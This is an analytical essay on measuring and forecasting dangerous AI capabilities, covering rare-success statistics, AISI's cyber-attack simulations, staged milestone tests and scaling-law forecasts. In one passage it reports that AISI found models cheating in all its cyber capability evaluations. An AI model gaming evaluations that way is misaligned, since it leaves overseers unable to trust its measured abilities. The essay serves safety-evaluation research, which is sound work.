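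If an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated "The Last Ones", and each step succeeds independently with the same probability, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. This rises to 19% of the time at 95% per step, and 72% at 99%. Real attacks won't follow these figures closely, because steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed step. A single very hard step could also hold the success rate near zero until a model learns to do it, however reliable the model is on the other steps.

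The Stanford formula also shows how quickly the rate of complete success could grow between assessments. Since *p* is exp(−loss), halving the loss per token replaces any exact-match rate with its square root. If the loss halved in each assessment interval, a success rate of 1% would rise to 10% at the next assessment, then 32%, then 56%. A longer task reaches 1% later, but its success rate then rises in the same way. A developer that noticed the 1% would have some warning, but one that tried the task only ten times would probably see no successes. Real models may not halve their loss on the relevant steps in one interval, so the developer would need to measure that loss on the dangerous task or something very close to it.

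Shah and colleagues observe that one of the best ways to find new capabilities is to deploy a model and see how people use it. This is sensible for ordinary abilities, and it directly measures the metric that matters. But if the ability is dangerous, this approach lets outsiders discover what assessors were supposed to find first.

All-or-nothing scoring can also underestimate danger. Many capability thresholds concern help that a model gives to a person, who may be able to do what the model can't. If a model gets nine steps of a ten-step procedure right and its user can manage the tenth, an exact-match test records a failure even though the two together succeed. A developer that relied on such a test would learn late that its model had crossed a threshold. Counting completed steps would measure the danger better.

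## Measuring rare successes on hazardous tasks

Rare successes are easy to miss in tests of dangerous capabilities. These tests tend to have a few long tasks, while ordinary benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of short questions, and testers often count only complete success. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* relies on six tasks to estimate what models can do on jobs that would take an expert eight hours or more.

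Scores on such tests can stay at zero for years and then climb quickly. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The zeros matter because developers act on them. Shah and colleagues write that developers would typically use dangerous-capability tests to argue that a model lacks an ability and so needs no safeguards against its misuse. But a test result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that nobody can be certain how far the real ability exceeds it.

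### What ten attempts can show

Let *q* be a model's true pass rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if testers could make any number of them. If attempts are independent, the model fails all ten with probability (1 − *q*)^10. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A tester who sees no success in ten attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only pass rates above about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. To rule out pass rates above 1%, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row.

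Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose one model succeeds in 0 of 10 attempts and its successor in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test takes the total of three successes as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would put them all in the same group of ten. There are 1,140 ways to choose three attempts out of twenty, and in 240 of them all three belong to the same model. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.21, well above the conventional limit of 0.05. This doesn't show that the models are equally good, since the same success rates over twenty attempts each (0 and 6 successes) would give a p-value of 0.02.

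Extra attempts can't make up for a shortage of tasks. A hundred attempts at each of six tasks would give precise pass rates for those six, but little information about a seventh. AISI warns that conventional statistical methods don't account for how attempts are grouped within tasks and tasks within subject areas, so they can over- or underestimate a model's capabilities.

A bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured capability and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. Some recorded successes are also not real. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When there are only three successes, testers need to check how the model achieved each one.

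### Average steps and full completions

AISI's 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones", produced this pattern of 0 of 10 followed by 3 of 10. The table below combines AISI's results with the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post written about four weeks after the model's announcement, describes that average as almost exactly tied with that of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

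| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true completion rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | at least 19 | 6 | 26–88% |

(The intervals are two-sided, which is why the first one ends at 31% instead of 26%. The newer checkpoint's six completions alone amount to 192 steps, or 19 per attempt, so its true average must be higher.)

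Most of the rise in average steps from Opus 4.6 to the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint came from the three attempts that completed every step. The checkpoint's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three completions account for 96 of those. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6 averaged.

A small gain in reliability on each step can greatly increase the share of completed attempts, as the earlier calculation for 32 independent steps showed. If one failure ends the attempt, we can also use the independence assumption to calculate the average number of steps completed.

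| Probability of success per step | Average steps completed | Attempts completed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |

Opus 4.6's average is close to the middle row, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's average is a little below the last row. On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 would complete about a fifth of its attempts and would fail ten in a row roughly 10% of the time. A modest gain in reliability and some luck could therefore explain the change from 0 to 3 completions.

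In reality, a few hard steps can stop a model that is reliable elsewhere. In AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary computer network. The steps also aren't independent. Retrying a failed step leaves fewer tokens for later ones, and what the model learns or misunderstands early in an attack affects later steps. These links can make full completion more or less likely than the table's figures, so the table is not a reliable way to convert an average number of steps into a completion rate.

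### Whether the first completion was a large advance

*How good is Mythos?* argues that the first completion was less impressive than it sounded, because Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt and Mythos Preview's average was only slightly above the trend in earlier models. The post does not estimate a trend in completions, because every older model had scored zero. Such small counts also change easily. The post gives GPT-5.5 two completions, but AISI later reported three.

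Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) takes the other side, at least for exploiting known software weaknesses, where its index of cyber benchmarks puts Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend. It traces part of the disagreement to the two checkpoints. The earlier one, which AISI tested first, was indeed close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave the newer, stronger one to the partner organisations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the version in use.

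The sceptical reading seems right for the earlier checkpoint. A p-value of 0.21 is weak evidence of any difference in completion rates, and the difference in average steps is moderate. Still, reaching step 28 shows that Opus 4.6 was close to finishing only if the last four steps were no harder than the rest.

The newer checkpoint's results are stronger evidence that the completion rate rose. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 0 of 10 for Opus 4.6 (a p-value of about 0.01), and it also completed "Cooling Tower" three times. The rate very probably did rise, but the earlier results were all zero, so they give no trend for judging whether it rose much faster than expected. AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one.

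### Partial credit and tests of single stages

When every attempt scores zero, the most direct remedy is to give credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" form nine milestones, which testers use to score progress towards the final objective.

But completing half the milestones doesn't mean a model is halfway to completing the attack. If the fifth milestone is much harder than the others, models may reach it quickly and then make no progress for several generations. Partial credit also doesn't measure a model's skill at stages it never reaches. "Cooling Tower" showed little about the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's skill with industrial systems, because the checkpoint got stuck before reaching them.

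Testers can get round this by starting the model at each stage in turn. In a method Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, testers divide a task into ordered milestones, set up the situation a successful agent would face at the start of each, and run the agent a few times from there. They then multiply the pass rates to estimate the pass rate for the whole task.

Suppose a task has four stages, and the model passes each 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task in about 0.8% of attempts, so ten full attempts will probably all fail. Ten attempts at each stage will usually produce about three successes per stage, so the tester can estimate the overall success rate. About one time in nine, however, at least one stage will record no success, and the estimate will be zero.

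Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined this method and a second one from Phuong and colleagues, which uses a model's performance under an expert's guidance to estimate how it would do alone. They found that both give less variable estimates than repeating the full task, but both introduce bias. Stages could introduce bias because a tester's prepared starting point may be tidier than the one the model would have left for itself, which makes the later stages too easy. The staged test also leaves out anything useful the model might have learned on the way, and any route it might have found that skips a milestone.

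If every stage records only failures, the conclusion depends on what a failed attempt costs an attacker. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse this case mathematically. Let *p* be the chance of passing any one of *k* milestones and *B* the number of tries at single milestones that the attacker can make. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is approximately:

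- *B* × *p*^*k* if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning
- (*B* × *p*)^*k* / *k*! if the attacker keeps every milestone already passed

With four milestones, doubling the number of tries doubles the risk in the first case, but multiplies it by sixteen in the second.

They apply this to a test with four milestones and ten failures at each. At the 97.5% confidence they use, these forty failures are still compatible with a pass rate of almost 9% at every milestone. If failure erases all progress, the results are enough to bound the chance of completion at 1% for up to 169 tries (185 with a computer-assisted calculation). If the attacker keeps all progress, that bound holds for only ten tries. Both figures assume that the model is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points, which the test can't check.

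### Sampling until the model succeeds

For short tasks, testers can make far more attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called PassUntil, in which a tester samples answers one at a time, checks each, and stops after one or two correct ones. The estimated pass rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of samples. Easy questions need few samples, so most of the computation goes to hard ones, for which Hu and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 samples.

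The researchers trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on a conventional test had pass rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. They then used the smaller models to predict the largest one's pass rate. Their best result was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted 5.987% and measured 5.990%. On a task that involves guessing films from emoji, their prediction for the second series was about 19% too high.

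The predictions assume much the same relationship between loss and exact answers as the *p*^*L* formula. Under this relationship, the rising pass rate forms a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale, and testers can extend that line to larger models. On five of eight unusual pattern-following tasks, however, the line bent and performance improved faster as the models grew, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". A developer who extended a straight line from the small models would have underestimated the large ones. On the other three tasks, at least one of the smallest models failed even with 100,000 samples.

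PassUntil also needs a task on which guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice questions, and on which each attempt uses few tokens. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 100,000 attempts at "The Last Ones" would require up to 10 trillion tokens. AISI has released optstop, a tool that saves tokens by continuing an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough. But a few hundred attempts would still be too few to detect a one-in-10,000 success rate.

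### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A model with millions of users will receive far more requests than testers can try, so even very rare harmful answers may occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from a small sample. For each request, they measure the probability that the model will respond harmfully, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities. After a logarithmic transformation, these probabilities tend to lie close to a straight line when plotted against how rare such requests are. Extending the line from a sample of 1,000 requests gives an estimate of the highest probability among, say, 90,000.

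Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst request came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because estimating the chance of any useful answer takes many more samples.

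The method forecasts how a model will behave over more requests, which can help a developer decide whether to release it, but it doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do. The researchers also assumed that later requests would resemble those in the sample, whereas people trying to misuse a model will adapt to its responses. Because the models had learned to refuse hazardous requests, the forecasts largely concern how often they fail to refuse. A highly capable model that refuses well could therefore get a low forecast, and its developer would still need to know what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

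### When a test reaches its ceiling

A test that has become too easy makes large gains look small, the opposite effect from a test that returns long rows of zeros. If one model completes 99% of steps and another completes 99.9%, and the steps are independent, they succeed on a ten-step task about 90% and 99% of the time, a difference that ten attempts could hardly detect. On a 320-step task, they succeed 4% and 73% of the time.

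Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to estimate how long a task the models can handle. But it says recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so the limit probably understates their lead over older models.

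If some of a test's questions are faulty, scores can hit a ceiling well below 100%, and people may disagree about where that ceiling is. On CyberGym, a benchmark of historical software vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* considers the benchmark unsaturated and treats the result as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the vulnerabilities are described too vaguely. It also found that the instructions don't make clear that a model must use the particular vulnerability described. Without that restriction, leading models cause a crash more than 95% of the time. If Epoch AI is right, many of the missing points reflect confusion about the task, and the two models' similar scores are poor evidence that their abilities are similar.

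AISI is developing harder simulations with active defences. When testers replace a saturated test, they should also run the older models on the new one. Otherwise, gains that built up over several assessment intervals may appear to have happened in one.

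## Predicting average scores and predicting single capabilities

A developer deciding how long it can wait before the next assessment needs a forecast as well as a test of its current model. Overall performance is much easier to forecast than particular abilities. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model's loss on a broad range of text falls so regularly with scale that a simple formula describes it. Average performance across many tasks also tends to rise with scale. But particular abilities can appear with little warning. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion.

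Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a single capability to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

### Why averages rise smoothly

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and models' scores on each one jump from 0% to 100% at some amount of compute. If these jumps are spread evenly over ten doublings of compute, each doubling adds ten tasks and raises the average by ten percentage points. The average follows a nearly straight line, even though the score on every task jumps.

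The steps don't have to be evenly spaced. Suppose each task has a 20% chance of jumping by 100 points during an assessment interval, independently of the others. The expected gain is 20 points for a single task and for an average of any number of tasks. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the gain typically differs from 20, is 40 points for a single task, about 10 for an average of 17 tasks, and 4 for an average of 100.

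This smoothing is weaker when tasks jump together, for instance because they all depend on the same underlying skill. If the correlation between any two tasks is *ρ* and the standard deviation for one task is *σ*, the standard deviation for an average of *n* tasks is:

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

If the correlation between tasks is 0.25, averaging over 100 tasks lowers the standard deviation only from 40 points to about 20, and adding more tasks barely lowers it further. A smooth average is therefore evidence that its tasks improve at different times, but it is little evidence of how abruptly each one improves.

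### Forecasts of average scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using three collections of text. They first fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss from its training compute and the amount of text per parameter. They then fitted a second curve, from the loss to the average error rate on 17 tasks:

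error = *ε* − *k* × exp(−*γ* × loss)

The researchers fitted *ε*, *k* and *γ* to the data. If *ε* and *k* are both 1 and *γ* is the length of the answer, the formula is the exact-match one Schaeffer and colleagues used. By combining the two curves, the researchers predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, using experiments that took about a twentieth of the model's compute.

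The accuracy depended on having a fairly large model to extrapolate from. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the second fit, the relative error of one forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The model they were predicting used about 280 times as much compute as the largest remaining model, compared with about 24 times as much as the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

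They also chose favourable tasks. From a set of 46, they kept 17 on which a model with only 154 million parameters already scored at least ten points above chance. Their main result therefore doesn't show that anyone can forecast an ability that small models lack.

Errors can be much larger when a forecast combines models from different developers. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Owen (2024), which extrapolated overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute and was off by up to 20 percentage points, twice the ten-point safety margin in the earlier examples. Owen combined public models from several families, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A developer that forecasts its next model from its own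 earlier ones should do better if it keeps its training methods the same.

### Forecasts of single tasks

Gadre and colleagues also forecast the same 6.9-billion-parameter model's error rate on four individual benchmarks. The relative errors ranged from about 2% to 82%. They were largest on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. The HellaSwag forecasts were off by about 80% for two of the three text collections. If the true error rate were 30%, an 80% relative error would mean a forecast of 6% or 54%.

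Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

The 39% figure probably understates how predictable large models are, because the study includes tasks that were too hard for most of its small models. Lourie and colleagues report that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but showed one in a group with a wider range of losses. Other irregularities are harder to attribute to limited data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one research team's models improved steadily while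 another's improved and then got worse. The two teams used some of the same training text but different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes the record of such forecasts as mixed, and notes that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. It also cites a finding that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training text stays the same, even if the architecture changes. A developer that changes its training text may therefore have to estimate the relationship between loss and ability again.

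#### Predicting when an ability will appear

If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this for some tasks. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and fine-tuning on more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. The researchers describe performance as flat until the loss falls to some value *E*, and as rising in a straight line after that:

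performance = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

They fine-tuned partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and measured how *E* changed. They then extrapolated this relationship down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They tested the forecast on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

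On all four benchmarks tested, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true value of *E* (a nat is the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms). Even an error that small in loss can correspond to a large error in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They calculated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size to test the forecast.

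This method would be awkward to use for dangerous capabilities. It typically needs at least a few hundred examples of the task, and a collection of worked examples for making a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. The researchers also designed it to predict when an ability begins to appear, and did not try to forecast accurately how fast it grows afterwards.

#### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

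Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying dimensions of ability. One dimension, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Three dimensions accounted for about 97%. They used these three to predict performance on other tasks, fitting curves to 47 weaker models and testing the predictions on 30 stronger ones.

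The predictions worked well on four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The researchers could often predict where performance would rise sharply using models that scored only slightly above chance. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and by September the curves had accurately predicted the results of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of tasks for AI agents from the results of weaker models.

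This is the most encouraging of the studies. Its curves use a model's scores on easy tests to predict its score on a harder one. Before a model is trained, the developer has no easy scores and must forecast them from compute, so the curves alone can't predict what the model will be able to do. The method could still save a tester a lot of work, because the easy tests cost little enough to run often.

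### How far ahead the forecasts reach

The table compares how far ahead the studies forecast with the fourfold compute interval between assessments in Anthropic's early policies and METR's template. The last column assumes that compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's hypothetical example, and that the forecasts work equally well for effective compute.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Number of fourfold intervals | Months at ninefold growth a year |
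|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average error on 17 tasks | about 20× | 2.2 | 16 |
| Overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU | 10× | 1.7 | 13 |
| Start of improvement on MMLU | 4.3× | 1.1 | 8 |
| Start of improvement on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 1.0 | 7 |
| Start of improvement on CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3× | 0.6 | 5 |
| Start of improvement on CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 0.5 | 4 |

The bottom four rows come from Snell and colleagues, who removed their strongest models one after another to see how early they could have made each forecast. A reach of 1.9 is too short for a fourfold interval. If an ability is equally likely to appear anywhere in the interval (on a logarithmic scale), the last assessment before it appears will be close enough to base a forecast on only about 46% of the time. A reach of 2.3 raises this to 60%.

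Forecasts can extend much further ahead once a model succeeds occasionally. Snell and colleagues contrast their own results with those of OpenAI, which predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in compute for abilities that had already begun to appear. This is a good reason to measure very low pass rates on dangerous tasks. Even one success in a thousand attempts gives testers at least a starting point for a trend. If they record only zeros, they must rely on a method that can predict about one interval ahead at best.

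None of these studies forecast the performance of a model released in 2026. The newest models that Ruan and colleagues tested came out by September 2024, so the published results don't show how well the methods work for today's leading models.

### The case for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities grow without large jumps relative to the inputs. They call this assumption "approximate continuity" and support it with four claims.

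The first is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. The work usually splits into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If different solutions can substitute for each other, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, and is smooth for much the same reason as an average over many tasks. AI Impacts' historical search found several events that put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. But because the search was so wide, Grace, one of the researchers, concluded that the chance of such a jump in AI was relatively low.

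Shah and colleagues' second claim is that AI's general capabilities have not tended to jump so far. They rely on forecasts of average scores by Owen and by Gadre's group, and on the finding by Ruan's group that the main dimension of ability rises smoothly across five orders of magnitude of compute.

They accept that performance on single tasks can jump, but their third claim is that dramatic jumps are rare and that some are artifacts of the metric. On most tasks with reported emergent abilities, the jump was no larger than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%. Two of these were GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse. In both cases, training compute increased roughly tenfold or more.

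Finally, they claim that specific arguments for future jumps are weak. The argument they find most convincing is that some skills become useful only above a threshold. For instance, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helps only once the model is large enough. But average performance with this technique still improves smoothly as models grow, and thresholds are common in other technologies without often causing large jumps. Overall, they consider the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust".

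### Testing the case

The evidence is much better for general capabilities than for dangerous ones. The historical argument concerns qualities that many people are trying to improve. Developers compete to make models better at programming and reasoning, but presumably not at helping with biological weapons. That skill may grow as a by-product, but the argument does not imply that it must grow smoothly.

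A developer that tracks many capabilities may see jumps fairly often, even if jumps in any one capability are rare. Suppose each dangerous capability has a 1% chance of jumping between one assessment and the next, independently of the others. A developer that tracks ten capabilities and tests four times a year would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one jump each year.

The 50-point finding is also less reassuring for attacks that are easy to repeat. If a model's pass rate on an attack rises from 0% to 40%, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success.

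The two exceptions offer some support for frequent testing. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute would have put at least one more assessment inside each tenfold increase. But as with Gopher's results on MMLU, an extra test would have shown the ability partly developed only if it grew gradually.

#### New training methods

All the forecasting methods assume that future models will resemble past ones in some way. Gadre and colleagues did not study fine-tuning after the main training run, and Snell and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to models with a very different architecture or training method. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much stronger ones would gain from written-out reasoning, but they had to try the technique on the weaker models first, which is impossible for a technique that doesn't exist yet.

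Shah and colleagues consider it unlikely but possible that a radically different training technique would follow its own scaling law and give a sudden improvement over the old technique.

They are also concerned about new elicitation methods. Someone outside the company could discover a way of prompting a released model that greatly improves its abilities, giving many users capabilities that have never been tested for safety. Because the developer has trained nothing new, a compute-based testing interval wouldn't prompt a new test.

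#### Growth over calendar time

The assumption of continuity doesn't apply to progress over calendar time. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump in capabilities over a short period if AI systems become as good as experts at AI research.

Their answer is that AI systems will also have to do much of the safety work. Progress might then look more manageable relative to the work of analysing and preparing for it. AI labour would help with automated tests, but some assessments can't speed up nearly as much. Researchers who compare people working with and without a model still have to recruit participants and give them time to do the task.

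### Whether a general score can warn of a dangerous skill

An aggregate score would be a useful warning if dangerous capabilities closely followed general ability. Ruan and colleagues found that a few dimensions of ability predicted performance on tasks as different as arithmetic and agent work, which gives some reason to think they might. But none of the tasks they describe measured help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so how closely these capabilities follow general ability remains an open question.

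Even with a strong correlation, predictions from general ability might not be precise enough to replace direct tests. Suppose general ability explains 80% of the variation in a dangerous-capability score, the same share as for the eight ordinary benchmarks, and the dangerous-capability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The predictions would then have a typical error of 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points, which is most of a ten-point safety margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one model in six would score at least 9 points higher than predicted.

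The correlation may also be weaker among the leading models, which matter most. The 80% figure comes from models that differ enormously in general ability. The leading models at any one time are much more alike, so specialised skills account for more of the difference between them. In the study by Ruan and colleagues, the third dimension mainly reflected programming, and programming scores were weighted heavily in the predictions for agent tasks. A developer that trains a model heavily on code could therefore make it much better at agent work, and plausibly at cyberattacks, than its general score suggests. A forecast based on programming scores should give better warning of this.

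Adding dangerous tasks to the aggregate score wouldn't solve the problem. If a model's pass rate on one task out of 100 rises from 0% to 90%, the average rises by only 0.9 points. Gadre and colleagues predicted their average to within one point under favourable conditions, so a developer could easily mistake this rise for ordinary forecasting error.

A general score is more useful as a warning than as evidence that a model is safe. An unexpectedly large rise suggests that many abilities have improved together, which is a good reason to test the dangerous ones early. But a score that stays on trend can hide a large gain in one skill, so the developer still has to test the dangerous capabilities directly.

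Direct tests cover only the skills someone thought to include. Ganguli and colleagues note that developers may not know about many of a model's abilities until a user happens to give it the right input. They cite AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing. Players found that, with the right inputs, they could get the model to discuss any topic.

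## Why skills may appear abruptly as models grow

The earlier example of a benchmark with 100 tasks assumed that the score on every task jumped, although the average rose smoothly. Several theories try to explain why a model would gain a skill all at once, and they imply different amounts of warning for testers.

### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered list. They make three assumptions:

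- A model either has a skill or lacks it, with nothing in between.
- Models learn the most useful skills first, so a larger model has all the skills of a smaller one plus some rarer ones.
- Usefulness follows a power law. The *k*-th skill on the list helps with a share of text proportional to 1/*k*^(*α*+1), where *α* is a positive constant.

Suppose a model's loss is *a* on text whose skill it has, and a higher value, *b*, on text whose skill it lacks. A model with the first *n* skills still has the higher loss on all text that needs a later one. Adding up those shares gives approximately:

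average loss = *a* + constant × *n*^(−*α*)

The average therefore falls along a smooth curve, although the model gains its skills one at a time. With *α* = 1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, for example:

| Skills learned | Average loss |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.030 |
| 40 | 0.015 |
| 80 | 0.008 |

Each doubling roughly halves the loss. The 40th skill lowers the average loss by less than 0.0004, too little to notice on a graph, but it lowers the loss from 1 to 0 on the text that needs this skill.

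Michaud and colleagues also assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters and that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each one. Real language models improve much more slowly than the one in the example. For Pythia, a family of open models, the researchers measured an *α* of about 0.083. At that rate, if compute is proportional to parameters times training text and the developer increases both in step with the number of skills, a fourfold increase in compute would nearly double the number of skills but reduce the part of the loss that training can remove by only about 5%. A developer watching the loss would therefore see little sign that almost half of the new model's skills were ones its predecessor lacked.

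#### How well the theory fits

The researchers first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network receives 100 bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, they learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the required structure into the data.

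The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens benefit from many skills, each of which helps a little. That would reconcile the theory with the results, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because gradual learning without discrete skills would produce the same pattern. They say the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest. The sharp drops could also be noise, since they didn't have several training runs at each size to compare.

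The researchers then tried to identify the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens. They put two tokens in the same group if similar changes to the smallest model's parameters would improve its predictions of both. The theory predicts that group sizes follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, and the researchers measured −1.24. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so quite different exponents would also have counted as a match.

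*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) develops a broader theory that appears to include this one as a special case. It suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. If so, each skill would improve steadily as models grow instead of appearing abruptly, and a tester might detect it while it is only partly developed.

#### Forecasting a skill from its frequency

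Michaud and colleagues suggest that a developer could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. With the Pythia exponent, a skill that helps half as often as another should need a model about 1.9 times as large and twice as much text, or nearly four times the compute. Removing half the text that teaches a dangerous skill would then delay it by about one fourfold increase in compute, the interval between assessments in Anthropic's early policies. This is only a suggestion so far, and the frequency would be difficult to estimate because a skill such as planning an experiment may help with text on many subjects.

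The theory also gives a reason to doubt compute as a measure. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training that repeats the same text, and assumes that the repeated passes add no new rare skills even though they use compute. A small collection of new specialist text might add a rare skill with very little compute.

### Tasks that combine skills

Most tasks that worry developers need several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) study how quickly a model learns to combine skills. They assume that understanding any piece of text takes a random set of skills, and that multiple-choice questions can reveal whether a model has understood it. They also assume that the published scaling laws for loss hold. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued the text in several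 ways. The rest roughly halves when a developer trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

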